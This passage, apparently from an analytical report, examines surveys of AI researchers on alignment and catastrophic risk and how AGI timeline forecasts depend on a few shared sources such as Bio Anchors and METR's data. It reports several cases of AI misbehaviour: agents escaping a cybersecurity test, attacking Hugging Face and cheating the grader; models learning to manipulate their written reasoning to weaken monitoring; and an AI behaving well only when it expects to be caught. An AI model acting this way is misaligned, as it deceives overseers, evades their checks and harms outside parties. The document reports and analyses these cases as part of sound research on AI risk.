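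In 2023, 54% of respondents called the alignment problem very important or one of the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Some may have thought it was too early to make progress, others that the problem could never be solved, and others may have cared more about something else. These reasons imply very different views of how solvable the problem is, and the survey does not distinguish between them.

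Portfolio reports that by December 2024, 72% of the researchers surveyed wanted more research on AI safety. This suggests that most expect such research to achieve something, though people also support research into problems they doubt anyone will solve. When asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. If most thought the current pace left too little time for alignment, more would probably have chosen a slower one.

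### Field's survey of 111 experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind these disagreements. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 111 took part, about two-thirds of them academics. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical concepts and how much they agreed with nine statements. They then read a short passage and rated the statements again.

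Their answers formed two clusters. People who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that we can always turn AIs off if they misbehave and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Field calls this view AI as a controllable tool. In the other cluster, AI as an uncontrollable agent, people who believed that advanced AIs will develop drives to preserve themselves also tended to believe that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field does not report how many people belonged to each cluster, because the clusters are patterns of correlation among answers.

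Many people also held beliefs from both clusters. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since people can exaggerate a risk that still deserves attention.

Field also asked whether existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI, and only 27% of respondents thought so. Average agreement on a five-point scale was 3.57 among safety researchers and 2.40 among academics.

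The survey is best known for showing how few experts knew the basic vocabulary of AI safety.

| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways for people to check and control AI that is more capable than they are | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |
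| Coherent extrapolated volition | Designing AI to pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Many experts were also unfamiliar with terms from their own field. For example, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in machine learning theory. People can understand an idea without knowing its name, and 51% of respondents agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives to preserve themselves, a large part of what instrumental convergence means.

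### Does unfamiliarity explain the disagreement?

People who knew the safety concepts were less likely to see AI as a controllable tool. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Of those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

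The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was weak, at −0.23. Squaring this gives about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Because so few respondents knew the concept, the gap between 29% and 41% amounts to only two or three people.

It is also unclear which causes which. Learning about safety research may make people worry, but people who worry have more reason to read it. Choice of career can produce the same pattern. Field's averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which implies that only seven of them rated the statements. Their average rating for whether we can always turn AIs off was 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, so none of the seven can have agreed. If all seven knew about scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over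 20%, which would explain part of the gap with the other respondents, but not most of it.

The reading passages are the only part of the survey that could show cause and effect. Field randomly assigned each person one of four texts: Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's warning about technology in general, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of near-term AI, or a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. None had a statistically significant effect on people's beliefs. This counts slightly against the idea that sceptics are sceptical only because they haven't heard the arguments. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the test could have detected only a large effect, and people can learn only a little from five minutes of reading.

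Sceptics could also argue the reverse. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, so they might be worried because they don't understand how real systems work. That correlation has the same weaknesses. In Field's data, unfamiliarity is correlated with scepticism and may explain a little of it.

### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

Most surveys ask about the chance of a catastrophe, often called "P(doom)". In its main question, AI Impacts asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

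| Group | When asked | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% | 16.2% |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Same | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in December 2024, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more and 26% at 25% or more.

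The safety leaders are a selected group, and selection can change the answer a lot. People who came to a public event on the subject at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% on nearly the same question beforehand. Selection may also affect the researchers' figures. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take the AI Impacts survey because he thought many of its questions were written from the perspective of people who expect doom, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many people declined for the same reason, the published figures are too high. Dietterich particularly objected to questions in which respondents had to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, but the main question about extinction does not require that assumption.

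In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security professionals, 33% expected humans to lose control of AI within ten years, with no way to regain it. That is high for people outside AI research, though most respondents had already worked on AI policy or risk.

The estimates are also rough. One of AI Impacts' questions covers only catastrophes that happen because people cannot control advanced AI. Those can't be more likely than catastrophes from AI advances of every kind, yet in 2023 the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the general question. AI Impacts says that the answers to its different wordings are similar, so the finding of at least a 5% chance is robust. That is fair for the general level of concern. But people who had worked out how much of the danger comes from failed alignment would not have given the higher number to the narrower question.

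### Why a risk estimate does not measure tractability

Two researchers can agree on the risk of an AI catastrophe but disagree about whether alignment will be solved. In a simple model, a catastrophe happens only if someone builds AGI, its makers fail to align it, and the failure is disastrous. One researcher might be certain that AGI will come, give alignment a 90% chance of success and think any failure would be disastrous. Another might give AGI a 25% chance, give alignment a 20% chance of success and think half of all failures would be disastrous. Both would put the risk at 10%.

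Tractability also depends on how much further effort would reduce the risk. Two people could agree on a 25% risk but disagree about whether doubling safety research would cut it to 10% or make no difference. Dario Amodei sees a 25% chance that things go "really really badly" and calls himself "relatively an optimist" (Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*).

Solving alignment would not remove all of the risk, because AI that obeys its owners perfectly could still help a small group seize permanent power. In the February 2026 survey, 73% of the safety leaders wanted more resources for preventing this. They leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing AI systems from taking over by themselves, although those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more. Only 15% put technical safety research among the three fields that most needed much more money. The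 others may consider it well funded already, so this does not show that they have given up on it.

People also mean different things by "doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that these estimates refer to different outcomes and rest on different assumptions about institutions and the difficulty of alignment. It gives 46% for Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback. That figure comes from a 2023 post, where he estimated the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

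An older and smaller survey came closer to asking about tractability. Bensinger (2021), in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, wrote to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended, and how likely it was to be drastically worse because humanity did too little technical safety research. For comparison, he suggested imagining 10,000 top researchers working together for 200 years before AGI.

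The median answers were 30% for AI not doing what people intended and 20% for too little research. If the second risk is mostly part of the first, the typical respondent thought a huge research effort would remove about two-thirds of the danger. This is a rough reading of two separate medians, but it suggests that most of these specialists thought alignment was solvable given enough time, though nobody expects to get 200 years.

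Some respondents explained in comments why they thought research would not be enough. One, who gave 66% and 26%, wrote that the builders of advanced AI might apply a solution badly or not at all, that alignment might always make a system less capable and so less competitive, and that solving it might be impossible. Another gave 90% and 20% because technical research was necessary but many other things would also have to go right.

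### The 3% figure

In April 2026, Nature published an article on whether warnings of AI doom are realistic. It cited a finding that only 3% of AI researchers rank existential risk as their top worry, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). The figure comes from the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues in which 51% of researchers called AGI inevitable. It seems to contradict the AI Impacts result that half of researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar.

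The surveys asked different questions. O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In the summer of 2024, 3,718 people wrote answers, which the team sorted into about 50 categories. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction in some distant decade, and is certain that fake videos are already influencing elections, could easily write about the videos. That researcher would be among the half who gave at least 10% in the AI Impacts survey, but not among the 3%.

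No single worry was common, either. Only 10.6% named malicious use, the most frequent answer, and 3.4% named existential risk. A further 4.0% named alignment and control, and smaller groups named advanced AI, human disempowerment or safety in general. Existential risk and these four related categories add up to at most 12%. For a fair comparison, four categories about how people use AI add up to nearly 25%. But Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% does not tell the full story, because more people worried about control or alignment.

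The same harms worry researchers most in both surveys. In AI Impacts' December 2024 round, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Intelligibberish concludes from the 3% that public debate is badly miscalibrated, but the survey can't show that because it had no questions about how likely anything was. It also doesn't show that researchers think alignment is easy, since they may worry little about it because it seems distant or imaginary.

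### The hopeful case

In his January 2026 essay *Alignment Is Not Solved But It Increasingly Looks Solvable*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, pointed out that newer models misbehave less often in automated tests. He also argued that people do not have to work out how to align a superintelligence by themselves. In his view, they need to build an AI that is about as good at alignment research as they are, make sure they can trust it, and have it help align its successors.

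In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic, proposes a similar route. Researchers would control both what AIs want and what they can do, well enough to use the AIs' work to make the next generation safe. This would divide alignment into a series of smaller problems, and researchers would have better tools at each stage.

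The plan to automate alignment research depends on the first automated researchers being trustworthy, and on people being able to tell. Some leaders at the February 2026 safety summit considered this a workable strategy, while others could not see how it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. They also disagreed about whether developers had mostly fixed the worrying behaviour in recent models.

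### The case that there will be no second chance

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment since before most of the field existed, makes the opposite case. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, set it out in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In outline, the argument is:

1. Developers do not write an AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and nobody can read the goals off the result.
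2. Training therefore gives an AI whatever drives happened to go with high scores, and in new circumstances those drives can lead elsewhere. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and people went on to invent sweeteners that supply almost none.
3. A superintelligence with slightly wrong drives would have its own uses for the resources that people need to live. It would not have to hate anyone.
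4. Researchers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to take over. The methods must then work the first time on an AI that is strong enough, because nobody could correct a failure.

Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity might solve alignment with much more time, and they want an international ban on building superintelligence in the meantime. They agree with many optimists that a solution exists, but disagree about whether anyone will find it before superintelligence is built.

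Carlsmith accepts that AIs may have alien motivations but denies that this makes disaster likely. He argues that an AI needs to follow instructions safely in the situations it will actually face, not to have values that would produce a good world if it had unlimited power. If developers can make it do so, any alien motivations it also has may never matter.

Researchers disagree mainly about whether an AI that behaves well in tests will still behave well when it has a real chance to seize power. An AI that behaves well only because it expects to be caught if it misbehaves would pass the same tests as one that can be trusted. Nobody can safely settle the question by giving an AI that chance, so both sides rely on evidence from weaker systems.

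In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test was graded and cheat (SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). MIRI's supporters can argue that training had taught the agents to seek high scores instead of what OpenAI intended. Optimists can reply that the agents sought a grade, not power, and that people found out what they had done and why. The incident is good evidence that current techniques are unreliable, but weaker evidence about what researchers will be able to do with several more years of work.

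### What Pachocki and Christiano said in September 2026

In the essay *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Mint, *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*). He called alignment the core problem in AI research and said OpenAI would keep looking for technical solutions and hold back further scaling when necessary. He also thought broader interventions were needed, including international coordination (The Tribune, *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’*).

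RBC-Ukraine's *Ми створили інопланетний розум* reports Pachocki's view that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, but that safety is still falling behind capability. OpenAI has relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but this safeguard, one of the main ones, is weakening because models are learning to manipulate that reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. The gap between safety and capability helps to reconcile Pachocki's view with Leike's, because models can misbehave less each year while the amount of trust people need to place in them grows faster.

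Christiano was more pessimistic. That same week OpenAI appointed him to its non-profit board, and he said he now saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*). His judgement concerns the current pace and effort, and leaves open the possibility that more time or a different approach would work.

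Critics often dismiss such warnings as marketing, or as attempts to attract rules that suit the largest companies. Marketing is an unlikely reason for a company to say it has not solved its central safety problem, especially when it is preparing to sell shares to the public. The criticism about rules is more plausible, because a slowdown that applied to everyone could still protect the companies already ahead.

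Competition was central to both the warnings and the responses. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think no lab can safely slow the race by itself. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, disagrees, saying the companies exaggerate the coordination problem and could simply stop. If he is right, competition is a weaker excuse than the labs suggest, but that gives no reason to expect them to stop.

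### Who agrees about what

No surveyed group has reached a consensus that technical work can align AGI-level systems in time. Most published researchers think alignment is important and unusually hard, and want more safety research. Nobody has asked them whether alignment research will succeed before AGI. A third of the experts in Field's survey knew little or nothing about the alignment problem.

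Researchers come closest to agreeing that today's techniques are not good enough for superintelligence. Leike, Pachocki, Christiano and MIRI all accept this, although they disagree about nearly everything that should follow from it. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger accepts it too (Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*). These are a few prominent people, not a representative sample, and most belong to the AI safety community or work with people who do. Still, some of them would benefit if they could say their own methods work, so their agreement that the methods fall short is stronger evidence than agreement that the methods are sufficient would be.

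Many of the same people seem to accept that alignment has a solution in principle, which is a weak claim because it includes no deadline for finding one. Yampolskiy is a well-known exception. He argues that nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely.

The safety community is deeply divided over whether researchers will solve alignment in time. The 59 safety leaders gave similar dates for AGI, but their estimates of the chance of catastrophe ran from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Part of that spread reflects different ideas of what counts as disempowerment, but a group that pressed its members to conform would probably have agreed more on the question it cares about most. However, many published researchers put the risk below 5% and none of the 59 did, so the people who see little danger were either not invited or did not come.

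## How much of the agreement comes from the same few sources?

Every date the safety leaders gave in February 2026 fell before 2046. They may have reached those dates independently, or most of them may have started from the same two or three analyses. Building a forecast from scratch takes months, so some borrowing is inevitable. The evidence on how much borrowing happens consists of one old survey, the reasons forecasters publish when they change their minds, and some facts about who works with whom.

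### Whom people said they trusted

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked people to say openly when they had taken their timeline from someone else. It also advertised a survey in which 91 users of that forum and of LessWrong, a related site where much of the AI safety community debates, ranked the three people whose views on timelines they deferred to most, as of October 2022.

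The two most common answers were "myself", meaning that the respondent had worked out a view independently, and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with roots in effective altruism. Each was at least twice as common as any answer below them. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, each mentioned at least twice as often as anyone further down. The organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because they thought the three relied on similar assumptions and arguments. On that view, the five most trusted people represented about three separate lines of thought.

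Many respondents relied on themselves, which is evidence against simple copying, but probably weaker evidence than it seems. One reader pointed out that it is "cool" in this community to have your own view, so people may claim one too readily. Another admitted that their own views were heavily influenced by the dates Cotra and Kokotajlo had given, including dates based on methods they would not have rated highly if they had seen them for the first time. The forum post gives the example of someone who spends 30 minutes putting their own numbers into Cotra's model and gets 2030. That person has made their own estimate, but any flaw in Cotra's model affects it too.

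Anyone could take the survey, so its respondents may not be typical even of the two forums. It also took place a month before ChatGPT launched, and nobody seems to have repeated it. It is good evidence that a few people had great influence in 2022, but it can't show who has influence now.

### Cotra's forecast and its weakest number

Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, was the source behind many of those answers. It treats the arrival of AGI as a race between two quantities:

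1. Cotra estimated how many operations it would take to train an AGI, using comparisons with biology. One was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and another was the computation performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She took a weighted average of several such guesses.
2. She estimated how fast the computing power available for one training run would grow, from trends in spending and in the price of chips.
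3. She estimated how fast better algorithms would reduce the number of operations needed.
4. AGI becomes likely around the time that the available computing power catches up with the requirement.

Cotra's forecast put AGI around the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of its assumptions held up well, including those about spending and chip prices. The worst error was the assumption that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year. A later comparison using real data put the figure at about 3.

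A small difference in this rate matters a lot because it compounds. If computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, as in that comparison, a gap that takes 10 years to close when algorithms improve threefold a year takes about 15 years when they improve 1.3-fold.

Cotra's main source for the rate was a single study of six image-recognition models, in which the computing power needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She judged that progress on a harder and vaguer goal would be slower, so she used a lower rate. She also drew on an older study by Katja Grace, relying on Christiano's summary of it. She warned readers that she had done "very little research" on this part of the model and that many of them would want to change it. Anyone who used her date without changing the rate was therefore relying on a weakly supported number.

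### Did pressure to look respectable delay the date?

One reader of the Astral Codex Ten post suggested instead that perhaps a date in the 2050s sounded reasonable in 2020, and Cotra would have adjusted some other input if the algorithm estimate had led to a much earlier date. The reader was accusing her of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of dishonesty. The reader's evidence was that in 2022 Cotra moved her date to 2040, in the same direction as opinion around her, and said the change came more from thinking and talking to people than from events.

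The post's author appears to have rejected this in a reply, arguing that Cotra had almost no other study to choose from and that her date would have been far too late even if she had rounded the study's figure up instead of down. The critic answered that Cotra had always had plenty of room to reach another result, since her 2022 revision changed about five inputs, but conceded that the social-pressure theory is worryingly hard to disprove.

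The arithmetic mostly supports the reply. If Cotra had used the study's 1.7 without lowering it, the 10-year gap in the example would have taken about 13 years instead of 15. So about two of the five extra years come from her own judgement, and the other three come from the study. Social pressure could have influenced her adjustment or her choice of biological comparisons, but she gave a technical reason for the adjustment. If there was any pressure, it made AGI look further away, while critics of the AI safety community usually allege the opposite.

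Later work also built on the model. In 2023 Tom Davidson, a former colleague of Cotra's, published a version in which AI speeds up AI research, and the median date moved from 2053 to 2043.

### One measurement behind many forecasts

By 2026 forecasters were relying less on Bio Anchors than on data from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and times them, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR also publishes a stricter version that requires 80% success. It first found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said in February that the whole tech world sometimes seemed to be waiting for the next update to one graph, METR's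 chart of time horizons.

The dates people derive from the graph depend heavily on the doubling time. Going from 10-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks (about a year of work) takes between seven and eight doublings. That is about four and a half years if each doubling takes seven months, or two and a half if each takes four. When METR revises its trend, everyone who uses it has reason to shift their forecasts in the same direction.

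Many people use METR's time-horizon data to forecast AI progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, judged progress largely by METR's doubling times. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) derived a median of three years to AGI from the same data, while predicting that the growth would slow. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, called the trend the best single piece of evidence for predicting when AI will automate coding.

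If the measurement is misleading, all these forecasts are wrong. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it is. Data from inside two companies suggest that AI completes real research tasks with 80% reliability only if they take a person up to about 9 minutes at Google, or 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolating from test scores gives limits 41 and 33 times as high. Part of the gap arises because METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and someone who already knows the project can be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam acknowledges that METR and the AI Futures Project had warned that real work would be harder than tests.

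METR's tasks are also becoming too short to measure the newest models. The longest takes only 30 hours, so Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, used the score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos on another index to estimate its 50% horizon at about 40 hours.

It is sensible for forecasters to use the best available measurement, but ten forecasts based on METR's graph all rely on the same data, so they should not be counted as ten independent pieces of evidence.

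### How the AI Futures Project changed its mind

The AI Futures Project publishes its reasons whenever it revises its dates, so its record is unusually useful for seeing why forecasts change. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the year in the title reflected Kokotajlo's own median when the group began writing. Lifland expected the key step in coding to come around 2030.

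| Revision | Forecast | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Later: AI automates coding in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) | A new model in which AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding |
| April 2026 | Earlier: mid-2028 or mid-2030 | METR's trend was faster; Claude Opus 4.6 was impressive |
| November 2026 | Earlier: AI that can replace a company's human researchers arrives in 2027 (all authors) | METR's report on Anthropic |

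Most of the reasons for the April revision in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concern evidence. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought AI would need from three years to one. In addition, researchers at AI companies whom the group respected kept predicting, in public and in private, that AI would soon automate AI research. The group said it gave these predictions some weight, but not much, because many other researchers disagreed.

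In a smaller revision that summer, Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time for one input than he otherwise would have, partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. In the LessWrong comments on April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, another forecaster first placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then checked the numbers and found they were close to Lifland's, adding that their views were not very stable. These forecasters use each other as reference points, but they say so openly, and doing so sometimes lengthens their timelines.

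The summer revision also shows how easily agreement between methods can mislead. The same few people chose the inputs to three methods, based on time horizons, on how much AI speeds up programmers and on company revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that the three "independently" gave almost the same date. Those who chose the inputs said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing, but might have favoured their existing views without noticing. Lifland had already seen the output of a simplified version.

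### Moving together

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts changes in the forecasts of 13 people, the forecasting site Metaculus, and FutureSearch itself, which builds AI forecasting tools. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, most of those who revised their dates moved them later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their dates moved them earlier.

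The longer version, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), lists the chart's weaknesses. People defined AGI differently, some changed their definition between forecasts, and the author rounded forecast dates and guessed at some of the ranges. The 13 people are also not independent sources. Four of them, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Nikola Jurkovic, have worked with the AI Futures Project, and two others, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, founded a company together.

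Even so, the common direction is unlikely to be chance. If ten people revised for unrelated reasons and were equally likely to move either way, all ten would move in the same direction about one time in 500. The chart can't show whether they were influenced by the same news or by each other.

Other observations could show whether forecasters were responding to evidence or following each other. If they were responding to evidence, people outside their circle who saw it should have revised their forecasts at about the same time, by amounts that depended on what they had expected. Forecasters should also be able to name the input that changed. If they were following each other, the less prominent forecasters should have revised their forecasts after the famous ones and ended up closer to them, whatever their own models implied. The clearest test comes when a piece of evidence turns out to be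 wrong. People who relied on it should then reverse their revisions, even if the person they admire does not.

By these standards, evidence explains most of the shift in early 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, reports that by early March her January forecast of time horizons was already clearly too low. She made this revision in response to events, whereas her 2022 revision had come mostly from reflection and conversation. By that spring, superforecasters, who mostly belong to other circles, had also moved their forecast date for AGI earlier.

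The shift towards later dates in 2025 is harder to explain, because progress was already accelerating when most of these forecasters made it. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which had appeared in 2024. Greenblatt's post suggests a possible reason for the shift. He found that METR's doubling time had shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025, but he had seen reasonable arguments for much larger jumps, which did not come. A forecaster can sensibly move to a later date when progress speeds up if it is still slower than expected. If a whole group shared the same high expectations, the same results would lead all of its members to move their dates later at once, without anyone copying anyone else.

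There are also signs that experts influence one another. The podcaster Wiblin recorded a video on why so many experts had lengthened their timelines, but before he could publish it, a "vibe shift" toward shorter timelines was well under way. He went through the new evidence point by point and thought it less decisive than it first looked. The forecaster who made the FutureSearch chart wrote that other people's revisions gave him a sense of where his own forecast would go next, which he took as a reason to revise it at once.

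His logic is sound for one person. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance, but expects to say 60% in three months, should say 60% now. But if many forecasters move early to where they expect the others to go, an initial shift in their forecasts can grow without any new evidence about AI.

### The November report

METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, with access to internal data and staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the acceleration.

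Forecasters responded within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called the report the single biggest source for their new dates. Before it, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also shifted strongly towards shorter timelines. Lifland and colleagues had used a simple model of Davidson's as one of their methods, so the two forecasts share some reasoning as well as data. Several of the other methods extrapolate figures that Anthropic or its staff supplied. They give dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, but much of that agreement comes from one company's figures.

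Hardly anyone outside Anthropic and METR can check the evidence. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but said that publishing the details would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Readers therefore have METR's conclusion without most of the reasons for it, which makes an informational cascade possible.

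How much weight the report deserves depends on whether METR would have contradicted Anthropic if the company had been exaggerating. There is some reason to think it would have. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration. Anthropic employees had estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On the other hand, METR needs Anthropic's permission to get access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR takes no money from the labs, but it has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people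 at AI companies.

Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for months. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, asked in *Quickly, There's No Time* whether people had really needed a few METR researchers to confirm it before they believed it, and worried that some were now overreacting. Waiting for confirmation was reasonable, because a company preparing to sell shares has an interest in claiming rapid progress and METR has less to gain. But relying on METR also means that dozens of revised forecasts depend on trust in one small team.

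Two weeks later, OpenAI published richer data about its own research and, on a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in its rate of progress. The two companies may differ, but anyone who revised their view because of the evidence should now move part of the way back or explain why Anthropic is the better guide. If hardly anyone does either, that will suggest the November shift came more from the mood than from the data.

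### A small world

The people behind these sources know each other well. Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors, now works at METR and is married to Christiano. He founded the organisation that METR grew out of and now sits on the board of OpenAI's non-profit. Mother Jones describes the non-profits that dominate the use of the term "AI safety" as a small world whose premises others still dispute. Such ties are common in small fields, but they make it more likely that a mistaken assumption reaches everyone before a critic finds it.

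Recruitment narrows the range of views further. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 people who entered a public forecasting survey. Most had heard of it through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, and they had very short timelines. Nearly 60% had worked on or studied AI, but for no more than five years. Doubters are less likely to read such a newsletter, and probably even less likely to join a frontier lab or become leaders in AI safety. Nobody can say how much this matters without records of what people believed before they joined.

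Funding is concentrated too. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was for years the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, and Cotra wrote Bio Anchors as its employee. Mowshowitz, whose commentary many people in the field read, mentions in *AI #196* that he also helps distribute "remarkably large amounts of money". Researchers who hope for a grant might hesitate to contradict the people who influence it. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) that online forums, forecasting and prize competitions helped build the community's shared way of thinking.

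However, Open Philanthropy has also paid for disagreement. In 2023 it ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI. It gave one first prize to economists who argued that low interest rates show markets do not expect AGI soon, and the other to an essay disputing a popular argument that alignment will suddenly fail. A funder that wanted only agreement would not have chosen these essays, but a few essay prizes are a much smaller incentive than years of salaries.

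Published papers give the clearest measure of how separate AI safety researchers are from AI ethics researchers, who focus more on present harms such as discrimination. *Mind the Gap!* (2025), by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, examined 6,442 papers from the two fields. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the fields. Some of this separation is ordinary specialisation, since the fields study different problems. The study also doesn't cover timelines, which people mostly debate on forums and in newsletters. But it shows that researchers in the two fields have few personal connections through which to hear each other's criticism, and ethics researchers are as cut off from the best arguments for near-term AGI as safety researchers are from the best arguments against it.

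### 241 voices, perhaps one source

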